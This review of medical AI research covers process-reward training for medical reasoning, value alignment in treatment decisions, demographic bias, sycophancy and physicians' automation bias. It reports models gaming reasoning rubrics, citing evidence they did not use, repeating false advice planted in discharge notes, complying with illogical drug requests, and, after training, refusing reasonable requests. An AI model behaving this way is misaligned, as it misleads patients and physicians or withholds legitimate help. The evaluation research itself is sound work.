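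Fleming-R1 was trained on questions made from a graph of more than 100,000 medical entities taken from Wikipedia. Each of these questions hides part of a path through the graph, such as one from a symptom to a mechanism, a test and a treatment. After the full training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MedXpertQA, a very difficult medical exam, had risen from 12.0% to 19.1%. An AI judge found a major reasoning flaw in 8.4% of its correct answers, compared with 19.8% for a rival model, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. The two models differ in too many ways for this to show that the graph helped, and the reward didn't check whether Fleming-R1's reasoning followed the path behind the question.

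### MedCEG: rewarding the links between findings

Mu and colleagues check a model's reasoning steps. They collected cases from medical exams, case reports and a medical journal's clinical challenges, and kept those that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B got right in fewer than half of 16 attempts. Gemini wrote rationales for these cases, and three AI models broke each rationale into short statements that link one concept to another. The researchers then built a graph from the statements that at least two of the three models extracted.

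To obtain the critical evidence graph that gives MedCEG its name, the method traces back from the correct diagnosis and discards everything that doesn't lead to it. It also removes shortcuts. If the graph links A to B, B to C and A directly to C, the direct link goes, so that the intermediate step stays visible. For the woman with her leg in plaster, the result might be:

- leg in plaster → raises the risk of → clot in a leg vein
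- swollen calf → suggests → clot in a leg vein
- clot in a leg vein → can cause → pulmonary embolism
- sudden breathlessness → suggests → pulmonary embolism

Llama-3.1-8B first learned to imitate reasoning based on such graphs, rewritten as prose. Mu and colleagues then applied GRPO with this reward:

reward = 0.6 × correct answer + 0.3 × reasoning + 0.1 × correct format

reasoning = 0.5 × concepts + 0.3 × links + 0.2 × chain

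The concepts score measures how closely the concepts in the response match those in the graph. The links score is the share of the graph's links that the response contains, and the chain score is the share that it joins into one connected argument.

Response 1 contains all four links and earns the full reward of 1. Response 2 contains only the second and third, and three of the five concepts. If a missing concept counts as zero, its reasoning score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55, and its total reward is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.87. (The real concepts score gives some credit for similar terms.)

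So MedCEG scores the two responses differently only because response 2 omits the plaster and the breathlessness. All three parts of the reasoning score measure how much of the reference graph the response reproduces, and none penalizes false additions. If response 2 mentioned both findings, it would earn full marks despite its false anatomy. Chen and colleagues' condition would be more likely to catch the error if the model put the false claim in its evidence summary, because no sound source would support it.

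For each stage of training, the table shows accuracy on two sets of exam questions and on MedCase, which requires the model to name the diagnosis without a list of options.

| Stage | MedQA | MedBullets | MedCase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.6% | 44.5% | 16.8% |
| After imitation | 72.0% | 59.1% | 28.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75.4% | 63.6% | 31.6% |

At least three-quarters of the improvement on each test came from imitation. The graph reward also seems to have contributed, because Mu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without it gave only slightly better results than imitation alone.

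### Toulmin-guided training: the parts of an argument

Zhan and colleagues based their method on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument, which has six parts. For the woman with her leg in plaster, they could be:

- Claim: she has a pulmonary embolism.
- Grounds: her leg has been in plaster for three weeks, her calf is swollen, and she suddenly became breathless.
- Warrant: clots can form in the veins of an immobile leg and travel through the heart to the lungs.
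- Backing: the established medical knowledge that supports the warrant.
- Rebuttal: pneumonia could explain the breathlessness and chest pain, but not the swollen calf.
- Qualifier: the diagnosis is likely, but she needs a scan to confirm it.

The same-side rule would be a false warrant, which a physician can find more easily when the text states it separately.

The training cases came from MedCaseReasoning. For each case, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated several versions of each part of the argument, an AI scoring tool called T-Eval rated them from 1 to 5, and DeepSeek-R1 combined the best into one argument. The smaller model learned to imitate these arguments in three stages, starting with the grounds and alternative diagnoses, then adding the warrant and backing, and finally the qualifier and claim.

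This is process supervision only in a loose sense. T-Eval's scores determine which examples the model imitates, but the model never receives a reward for its own steps. Training a 3-billion-parameter model this way took less processor time than with GRPO (3.4 hours compared with 8.3), not counting the work of generating the examples.

Diagnostic accuracy was about the same as with answer-only GRPO, at 32.6 and 32.8 out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B. T-Eval gives partial credit for a close diagnosis, so these figures aren't percentages of correct diagnoses.

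The qualifiers, which state the model's confidence, may be the most useful result. In a test of 50 cases with five runs each, the trained 3-billion-parameter model was right 14% of the time when it stated low confidence, 44% at medium confidence and 82% at high confidence. A model that learned the same kind of argument in a single stage was right only 35% of the time at high confidence. But the 82% figure is based on 43 responses, which could have come from as few as nine cases.

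### FaithMed: rewarding the use of evidence

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual steps. Before answering a question, its models search a library of textbooks, guidelines and research papers, and they can do so several times. The criteria for these rewards follow the five stages of evidence-based medicine. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter model's scores on each stage before and after training.

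| Stage | Example of a criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Identifies the findings that decide the answer | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Acquire | Searches for a specific missing fact | 30.2 | 53.9 |
| Appraise | Reports the cited passages accurately | 26.1 | 48.5 |
| Apply | Checks that the evidence fits this patient | 23.3 | 41.4 |
| Assess | Admits uncertainty when the evidence is weak | 9.0 | 19.1 |

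Zhang and colleagues designed 26 criteria with clinicians and had an AI judge apply them to 300 responses from DeepSeek-R1. They merged criteria that overlapped, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed those that the responses met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. A medical expert edited the remaining 15. This procedure favours criteria that distinguish between responses, but those criteria aren't necessarily the most important for patients. If DeepSeek-R1 had nearly always broken a safety rule, the procedure would have removed it, although it might have been the rule most worth teaching.

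During training, an AI judge marks each step only on the relevant stages, so an early search doesn't lose marks for a badly argued conclusion. The program then compares the step with similar steps in other responses to the same question:

total advantage = answer advantage + 0.05 × step advantage

The weight of 0.05 is small. If the key steps in responses 1 and 2 had step advantages of +1 and −1, their total advantages would be 1.05 and 0.95. Training would still reinforce the false anatomy almost as strongly as the correct version. The step reward matters most when the responses are all correct or all wrong, because the answer advantage is then zero.

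Even so, it improved the answers. Average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks was 61.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 56.5% after answer-only training. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 47.8% and 41.0%. More than half of the larger model's gain came from one test of medical calculations, where its score rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On another test, the larger model did slightly worse than with answer-only training.

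Assigning each process reward to the right step seems to have been essential. When Zhang and colleagues instead gave one process reward for the whole response, later mistakes also lowered the reward for a useful search, and the larger model averaged 56.8%, almost the same as with no process reward.

### Is the reasoning better, or only closer to the rubric?

FaithMed's reasoning scores come from the same 15 criteria that the model was trained to satisfy. When Zhang and colleagues left a stage out of the reward, the score for that stage usually fell the most. They take this as evidence that the criteria target distinct parts of reasoning, but we'd expect the same result if the model were only learning to score well on the criteria.

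To meet the criterion for premature closure, a response has to name a tempting diagnosis, find evidence against it and switch to a better one. A model that goes straight to the right diagnosis therefore fails, even though it could have passed by inventing a false start.

The accuracy gains are better evidence that FaithMed improved more than the wording, since the step criteria don't include the correct answer. On MedXpertQA, which Zhang and colleagues kept out of training, the larger model scored 28.2% with FaithMed and 22.0% with answer-only training. But better searches could explain this gain even if the model's later reasoning was no better.

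MedCEG's evaluation is somewhat more independent of its training. Mu and colleagues took 2,000 correct answers from each of five models and had three AI judges score the reasoning on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical coherence. MedCEG scored 8.64 out of 10, and the next best model scored 7.89. AlphaMed-8B, which was rewarded only for its final answers, matched MedCEG's accuracy on MedQA but scored 0.98 out of 2 for coherence. Because all the judged answers were correct, accuracy can't explain these gaps.

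The judges may still have favoured MedCEG's style. The paper names the third judge as GPT-5 in one place and Gemini 2.5 Pro in another, and Gemini wrote the rationales behind MedCEG's training. Human experts scored 500 of the responses, but Mu and colleagues used those scores to check the AI judges, not to compare the models. The AI judges' scores were within half a point of the experts' scores 73.6% of the time.

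The risk of circularity looks greatest for the Toulmin method, because T-Eval was used both to choose the training examples and to grade the results. Yet T-Eval scored the method's reasoning no higher than answer-only GRPO's (72.8 versus 73.1 for Qwen2.5-7B). Three clinicians rated responses to 50 cases without knowing which method had produced each one, and they gave the Toulmin method 71 out of 100 and GRPO 61.

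This is the best evidence that any of these methods improves reasoning in a way that clinicians recognise. The GRPO model started from one trained on the same kind of structured argument, so the format probably didn't reveal which model wrote each response. However, the clinicians used T-Eval's criteria, which favour responses that explicitly state a warrant and a qualifier, and they agreed with each other only moderately. They also rated the diagnoses little better, at 53.3 against 51.7. T-Eval scored the two methods equally, although Zhan and colleagues say that the clinicians' ranking mirrors T-Eval's. Either T-Eval doesn't measure something that clinicians value, or the 50 cases were unusual.

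### Do the answers depend on the better steps?

A model could learn to write better steps and still reach its answer in some other way. Of the methods here, only MedAgent-R1 came with an experiment that addresses this. Chen and colleagues replaced the evidence the model had found with passages for unrelated questions, or removed it.

| Training | Accuracy with its own evidence | With irrelevant evidence | With no evidence |
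|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Answer-only reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Credit only for supported answers | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

The answer-only model lost little accuracy, which suggests that it often answered from memory and cited evidence it hadn't used. The model that received credit only for supported answers relied on the evidence much more. The size of each drop is uncertain because the first column appears to come from the full benchmarks and the other two from a sample of 800 questions. But this difference in samples can't explain the 11-point gap between the last two models when both had irrelevant evidence.

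The experiment shows that the evidence as a whole affected the answers, but not that each cited claim did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce that claims are supported, but not that the evidence influenced the decision.

Greater dependence on evidence also carries a risk. If a hospital's search tool returned the wrong guideline, the model with the better citations would probably make more mistakes than the one that ignored its sources. A safer model would flag irrelevant passages to the physician. FaithMed has a criterion for this, but Zhang and colleagues don't test whether meeting it prevents wrong answers.

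The papers on MedCEG, the Toulmin method and FaithMed do not report testing whether changing the written steps changes the answer. There is reason to test this in models of this size, because in Xu and colleagues' experiments on small open models, most edits to a question changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning chain.

MedCEG's graphs could help with such a test. Each graph lists the findings that lead to the diagnosis, so researchers could remove the overlapping reasons together, as Afolabi and colleagues recommend, or remove all but one route to the diagnosis. They could then see whether the model's answer changes as its reasoning implies.

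## Whose judgement and values should a medical AI follow?

A medical AI should take its probabilities from the best available evidence. Where several treatments are reasonable, it should let the patient decide which outcomes matter most. Guidelines can rule out bad options, but they can't settle a choice that depends on what a patient is willing to risk. In studies from 2024 to 2026, language models often fell short of this. They adjusted only modestly to patients' stated wishes and changed their advice according to details such as income. Some wrote medical nonsense because a user asked for it.

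### Where values enter a decision

Suppose two patients each have a 15% chance of a clot in the lung, and the hospital can't scan them until morning. Their physician has to decide whether to start a drug tonight that prevents clotting but can cause serious bleeding. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, worked out a rule for such decisions in the 1970s. Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average when

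p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

For the first patient, the benefit is nine times the harm (H = 1, B = 9), so the threshold is 1/10, or 10%, and the physician should treat. For the second, the benefit is three times the harm (H = 1, B = 3), so the threshold is 1/4, or 25%, and the physician should wait.

The two patients may be medically identical. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so the second patient would have the same 25% threshold if she dreaded a bleed three times as much as the first patient does (H = 3, B = 9). A more accurate estimate than 15% wouldn't help the physician choose between the two patients' thresholds.

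Every recommendation implies some ratio of benefit to harm, even if no one has thought about it. Withholding the drug at 15% makes sense only if the benefit is less than about 5.7 times the harm (0.85/0.15). A language model that recommends waiting without asking the patient anything has in effect made that judgement for her.

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a specialist, a patient and an insurer might disagree about treatment. A healthy 14-year-old boy is shorter than about 90% of boys his age. His growth hormone peaks at 8 units in a test where the normal level is above 10 in the United States but above 7 in many other countries. A specialist might doubt that two years of daily injections are worth the small chance of extra height. The boy might want them even for two centimetres, and his insurer might refuse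 to pay. GPT-4 argued for treatment when prompted to act as the boy's specialist and against it when prompted to act as the insurer.

### Who could set the priorities?

Clinical guidelines are an obvious choice for a medical AI to follow because they summarise more evidence than any physician can read, and anyone can check a recommendation against them. But their writers have already decided how to balance harm and benefit, usually for a typical patient. Even a guideline about a measurement can contain such choices. Yu and colleagues describe how, until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting a common estimate of kidney function according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment made the estimate more accurate, but hospitals began to object that it could delay Black patients' access to transplants. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race. Guidelines can also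 recommend a treatment the patient can't get, a problem raised in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI's Defining Issue*.

A panel of experts can judge cases that no guideline covers, and it reduces the influence of individual physicians' quirks. But experts often disagree about these cases. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 US physicians to choose between two reasonable options in each of 50 ethical dilemmas. In 24 of them, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. A model trained to follow the majority would present a narrowly preferred option as the medical answer, even though a different panel might have chosen the other one.

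Experts may not agree on what good reasoning looks like. In *Intelligence without intuition*, Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026) had five physiotherapists rate three models' reasoning about back pain. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of their combined ratings was 0.12 overall and zero for the quality of the reasoning. Most ratings were high, which leaves little real variation to detect, but ratings this unreliable are still a poor basis for a standard.

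The treating physician has met the patient, knows things that aren't in the record, and is accountable for the outcome. In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), the physician Andrew Parsons argues that doctors are still better than AI at weighing treatment options. The evidence is mixed, since o1-preview far outscored physicians on treatment decisions, though in a small test with generous marking. Following each physician's judgement also raises a problem of fairness. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs predicted regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences did. A model that copied each physician would preserve those differences and could never correct the physician's mistakes.

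The patient has the best claim to set H and B, because the patient lives with the result. Decision analysts can measure such preferences with methods like the standard gamble. A person with a chronic illness imagines choosing between ten more years with the illness and a treatment that gives ten healthy years with probability p but otherwise kills. The interviewer varies p until the person has no preference between the two. If that happens at p = 0.9, life with the illness has a utility of 0.9, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for good health.

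Yu and colleagues caution that the answers depend on how the interviewer words the question, and the interviews take time. Analysts therefore often use averages from population surveys, which may not fit the individual patient. A language model could hold these conversations cheaply, but Basu quotes a warning from three ethicists that models might subtly steer patients towards certain values while the patients are still making up their minds. A patient's authority also doesn't extend to facts, such as whether an antibiotic works against a virus, or to resources that other patients need.

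Those limits are the best argument for giving the health system or the payer a say. When two people need the last appointment of the day, neither one's preferences can settle who gets it, and someone has to consider the budget. But financial interests could then pass for medical advice. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a 60-year-old man with back pain. A hospital that earns money from each scan has shaped one AI system, which recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious causes. An insurer has tuned another, which recommends physiotherapy and waiting. Both plans are medically defensible, so neither the patient nor his physician could detect the financial motive from the advice alone.

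In the most defensible arrangement, probabilities come from research evidence, guidelines define the reasonable options, and the patient chooses among them with a physician's help. If a health system has to ration care, it should do so through published rules, and the AI should tell the patient when cost has ruled out an option.

### What do current models prioritise?

Chandak and colleagues also gave their 50 dilemmas to 12 models, ten times each, with instructions to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient. One case asks whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily, which protects the patient from harm but overrides the patient's wishes. The researchers coded how each option affected four values that are standard in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (serving the patient's interests), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and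 justice (fairness between people). An option scored +1 if it promoted a value, −1 if it violated it and 0 if it did neither. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Each d is the difference between the two options' scores on one value, and each w is the weight that best explains the choices. The researchers then rescaled the four weights to add up to 100%.

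The physicians as a group gave autonomy a weight of 43.7%. Eight of the 12 models had profiles about as close to the group's as individual physicians' profiles were. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a weight of only 6% to 13%, even though every case includes the wishes of the patient or the patient's representative.

The weights are not very reliable. When other physicians recoded the options, the top-ranked value changed for six of the 12 models. The comparison with physicians changed less, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians.

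A deeper problem is that the method treats every difference in choices as a difference in values. Two physicians who care equally about autonomy may disagree about holding a patient because one thinks suicide is more likely. Most practitioners in the US survey would have given antibiotics to a patient who almost certainly had no infection, but they chose this because they overestimated the chance of infection, not because they were unusually afraid of it.

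A typical model also gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and was no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. In its explanations, it usually mentioned the values on both sides before choosing one. Chandak and colleagues worry that a single popular model would apply one set of priorities to huge numbers of patients, who could otherwise seek a second opinion from a doctor with different priorities.

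The worry is reasonable, but consistency itself isn't the fault. Each physician answered each case only once, so we can't tell from the study whether individual physicians would have varied more than the models. A model that matched a 55–45 split among physicians by answering at random would be worse, because a patient's treatment would depend on luck. The advice should change with the patient's situation and wishes. When the researchers reversed the ethically important details of the cases, three leading models changed 23% of their answers, compared with 3% when they answered the original cases again. The models therefore responded to those details, though nobody has established how many answers should have changed.

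Basu found that models' recommendations differed even when the patient had expressed no preference. GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 on a 1-to-5 scale of aggressiveness, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. Each model rated its own recommendations, so part of the gap may come from differences in how they used the scale.

A group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, a co-author of both Yu's and Chandak's papers, has proposed adding labels to medical AI tools to reveal their priorities, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* says a label could state, for example, whether a tool favours aggressive treatment or puts autonomy before preventing harm. Testers would fill in much of the label by comparing the tool's answers to difficult cases with those of patients,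 clinicians, insurers and others. A single label might be too crude, since GPT-5.2 rated its advice a 4 in Basu's heart case and a 3 in the cancer case. A label would also only warn patients about a tool's priorities, when many would want the tool to use their own.

### Can a model adopt someone else's priorities?

In 2024, Kohane tested this with a decision clinicians face daily, which of two patients gets tomorrow's only free appointment. He chose between the patients in 200 invented pairs, and three models each judged the same pairs three times. The models then saw his decisions on 100 other pairs and tried again. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* reports the agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance.

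| Model | Agreement with Kohane, before and after examples | Agreement between the model's own runs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 → 0.26 | −0.14 → 0.19 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.26 → 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.09 → −0.16 |

The examples brought GPT-4o's decisions slightly closer to Kohane's and moved the other two models' further away. These changes are about as large as the variation between runs, so they may mean little. The last column is more informative because it shows that each model's decisions were barely consistent from one run to the next, and a model can't reliably follow a physician's priorities if it reverses its own decisions.

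Kohane also tried an easier task with a clear ranking, in which patients with life-shortening diseases came before those with milder ones. Claude matched his choices perfectly. When he changed the rule to put anyone with eye pain first, Claude's agreement fell to 0.31, and showing it examples did not raise it. Claude had apparently matched him at first because it would have used the original ranking anyway.

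To summarise the results, Kohane proposed an Alignment Compliance Index, which adds the change in a model's agreement with the physician to the change in its agreement with itself across repeated runs. The index can be misleading because it can rise even when agreement with the physician falls. GPT-4o scored highest, at 1.07, when told to choose the patient who stood to gain more years of healthy life. Its three runs became identical, but its agreement with Kohane fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

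All three models are long out of date, and the newer ones in Chandak's study were far more consistent, although on different decisions. It is less clear whether they follow an individual's priorities any better. Basu tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to take more account of a patient's preferences in the heart case. One of the two most successful prompts had the model score each treatment against those preferences, and the other had it disclose its own leanings first. Each raised the share of recommendations that moved in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, but that is only a change from four to five of the eight preferences in the calculation. Telling the model to list the patient's values before reasoning made its recommendations slightly less responsive.

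### Advice that changes with the patient's background

A patient's circumstances should sometimes affect a medical decision. Someone who sleeps on the street may need a hospital bed for an illness that others can recover from at home. But models also change their advice when a patient's circumstances give no good reason to.

The largest study, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, changing the patient's background but not the clinical details. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for patients with low incomes.

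All nine models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found related problems in three Chinese models. One of them, Qwen, estimated that women needed less pain medication.

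A patient's background can be useful evidence, because some illnesses are more common in some groups. But that can't explain why the models recommended more scans for wealthier patients, since poorer people tend to have worse health, which would be a reason to scan them more. The likelier explanation is that the models learned from descriptions of care as people receive it, in which wealthier patients get more tests. This is also an argument against training a model simply to match what physicians have done in the past.

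The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found some promise in prompting and other corrections. A hospital could also run a version of Omar's test on its own cases before adopting a model, changing only the patient's background and comparing the advice.

### Agreeing with the user

A model that follows a patient's values shouldn't also accept the patient's mistakes. In the threshold, a patient's dread of bleeding should change H, but her certainty that she has no clot should not change p. Many models fail to make this distinction because developers train them to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* explains that assuming the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy.

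Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether five models would comply with illogical requests about 50 drugs, such as to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and the small Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B did best but refused only 21. Ignorance of the drug names can't explain these results, because all five models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly in earlier work.

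Simple instructions helped a great deal. When told they could refuse and reminded to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. But such a prompt works only if someone has foreseen the kind of mistake the user will make.

Chen and colleagues therefore also trained two of the models on 300 examples of refusing illogical requests. After training, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that weren't in its training, up from 12. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama3-8B with only 12. They describe this as a successful balance because the models explained their refusals, but patients might object to having at least a quarter of their reasonable requests refused.

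Newer models may handle the Tylenol question better, but they still defer to sources that look authoritative, as GPT-5.4 did in Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiments. Omar's group at Mount Sinai put a false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes, such as telling a patient with a bleeding gullet to drink cold milk. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) reports that models frequently repeated the bad advice. These notes misled the models more easily than errors in social media conversations did, according to HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026). It is sensible for a model to give a physician's note more weight than a social media post, but if the model stops checking the note, a physician who has made a mistake gets it back as a second opinion.

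### Can population statistics guide the care of one patient?

Toma and Yusupov argue that physicians' judgement will always be necessary because AI systems learn from populations, while medicine treats individuals. Training reduces a model's average error over many patients, so its output for a new patient is also a kind of average. They give the example of a classifier that detects pneumonia with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. When it flags an X-ray, the physician can't tell from those figures whether this patient has pneumonia or the result is a false alarm. Toma and Yusupov accept that a model can estimate a probability for an individual, such as 87%, but maintain that clinical decisions often demand a definite answer, which no amount of data can supply.

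They are right that statistics can't provide certainty, but neither can physicians. Like statistics, a physician's experience comes from past patients, but from far fewer of them. The practitioners who overestimated the chance of infection were using their judgement, and it made their decisions worse.

Treatment also doesn't require certainty. If the patient with the flagged X-ray had a 10% chance of pneumonia beforehand, the flag raises it to 51% by Bayes' rule. That is enough to justify treatment at a threshold of 10% or 25%, even though the patient may well not have pneumonia.

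Toma and Yusupov also point out that physicians notice things no current system takes in together, such as the smell of a patient's breath, a tremor in the voice or a worried glance between relatives. These observations can be valuable, but they are further evidence, which might move the 51% up or down without turning it into a yes or no.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. A probability is useful only if the patient resembles the people whose data produced it. Toma and Yusupov cite classifiers, trained on X-rays from people of mixed ages, that raised far too many false alarms on children's wrists. Children's bones have growth plates, areas of cartilage that adult bones lack. Toma and Yusupov recommend alerts when a patient's data fall outside the range of a model's training data, so that physicians know when to distrust its estimate.

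Population averages are a poorer guide to a patient's values than to her risks, and they are easier to replace when it comes to values. Nobody can know in advance whether a drug will make her bleed, so her physician has to rely on what happened to similar people. But the physician, or a model, can ask her how much she fears bleeding.

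## Does seeing the reasoning help people decide when to rely on the AI?

Seeing an AI system's reasons tends to make people accept more of its advice, but in most medical experiments it did little to help them catch the system's mistakes. The best result for written reasons comes from a test of logic questions, where readers could check each step against the question. In one trial, a warning that a particular answer might be wrong helped physicians, and the warning didn't depend on the AI's explanation of its reasoning.

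### Two ways to go wrong

A physician can accept an AI's wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject its correct advice (under-reliance). Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it.

Suppose an AI advises on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. The invented figures below compare physicians who see no explanation with physicians who see one of two kinds of explanation. Assume that rejecting correct advice always leads to a bad decision and rejecting wrong advice always leads to a good one.

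| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | All advice accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 8 | 64 | 68 |
| Explanation A | 72 | 2 | 74 | 90 |
| Explanation B | 60 | 14 | 74 | 66 |

Explanation A helps physicians tell right advice from wrong, while explanation B makes their decisions slightly worse. Researchers who measured only how much physicians trusted the AI could rate the two as equally successful, because both raise acceptance from 64 to 74.

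Overall accuracy can also mislead. With an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases, a physician who accepted all its advice would make 80 good decisions, 12 more than with no explanation, without spotting any of its errors. If the AI were right in only half the cases, the same physician would make 50 good decisions. Researchers therefore need to report both how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

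### How often physicians accept wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so wrong suggestions lowered accuracy in both groups, but less among the very experienced.

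Language models can also generate arguments for their wrong answers. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 44 physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

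*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the altered cases. A 55-year-old woman has drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that gets worse during the day. Her blood contains antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The reasons given for it included the result of an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, but the case contained no such result. Anyone who compared the reasons with the case could have found the error.

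Physicians who had flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who had accurate ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Only half the cases differed between the groups, so if those cases accounted for the whole 11.6-point gap in diagnostic reasoning, the gap on them would be about 23 points.

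The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from losing three helpful suggestions rather than from being misled by three bad ones. Because everyone took the course, the results also don't show whether the course helped.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians direct evidence that an AI was wrong. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

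In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labeled "highly sensitive" to the drug. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' treatment decisions helped hide the error. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. Anyone who looked only at these recovery rates would have concluded that the labels were correct. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups.

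In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, when both ratings should have been zero.

Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians in the first experiment how reliable they thought the AI was. These ratings did not predict which patients the physicians treated, so a survey of trust would not have shown how much they relied on the AI.

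The labels might have had the same effect if they had come from a person. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, without telling them that the classification came from an AI. They also accept that a physician who knows nothing about the disease can sensibly defer to a classification. That justifies the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

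### Showing where the AI looked

The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* saw labels without reasons. An explanation might have shown them that the labels had no sound basis, and US regulators have encouraged developers to make a model's logic visible for this purpose. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the idea in a 2023 *JAMA* study, before LLMs were common in hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with sudden respiratory failure. An AI classifier rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

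Half of the participants also saw a heatmap that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the rating. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the classifiers. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density instead of the lungs.

Without AI, the participants were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist reports how far their accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

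| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased classifier | −11.3 | −9.1 |

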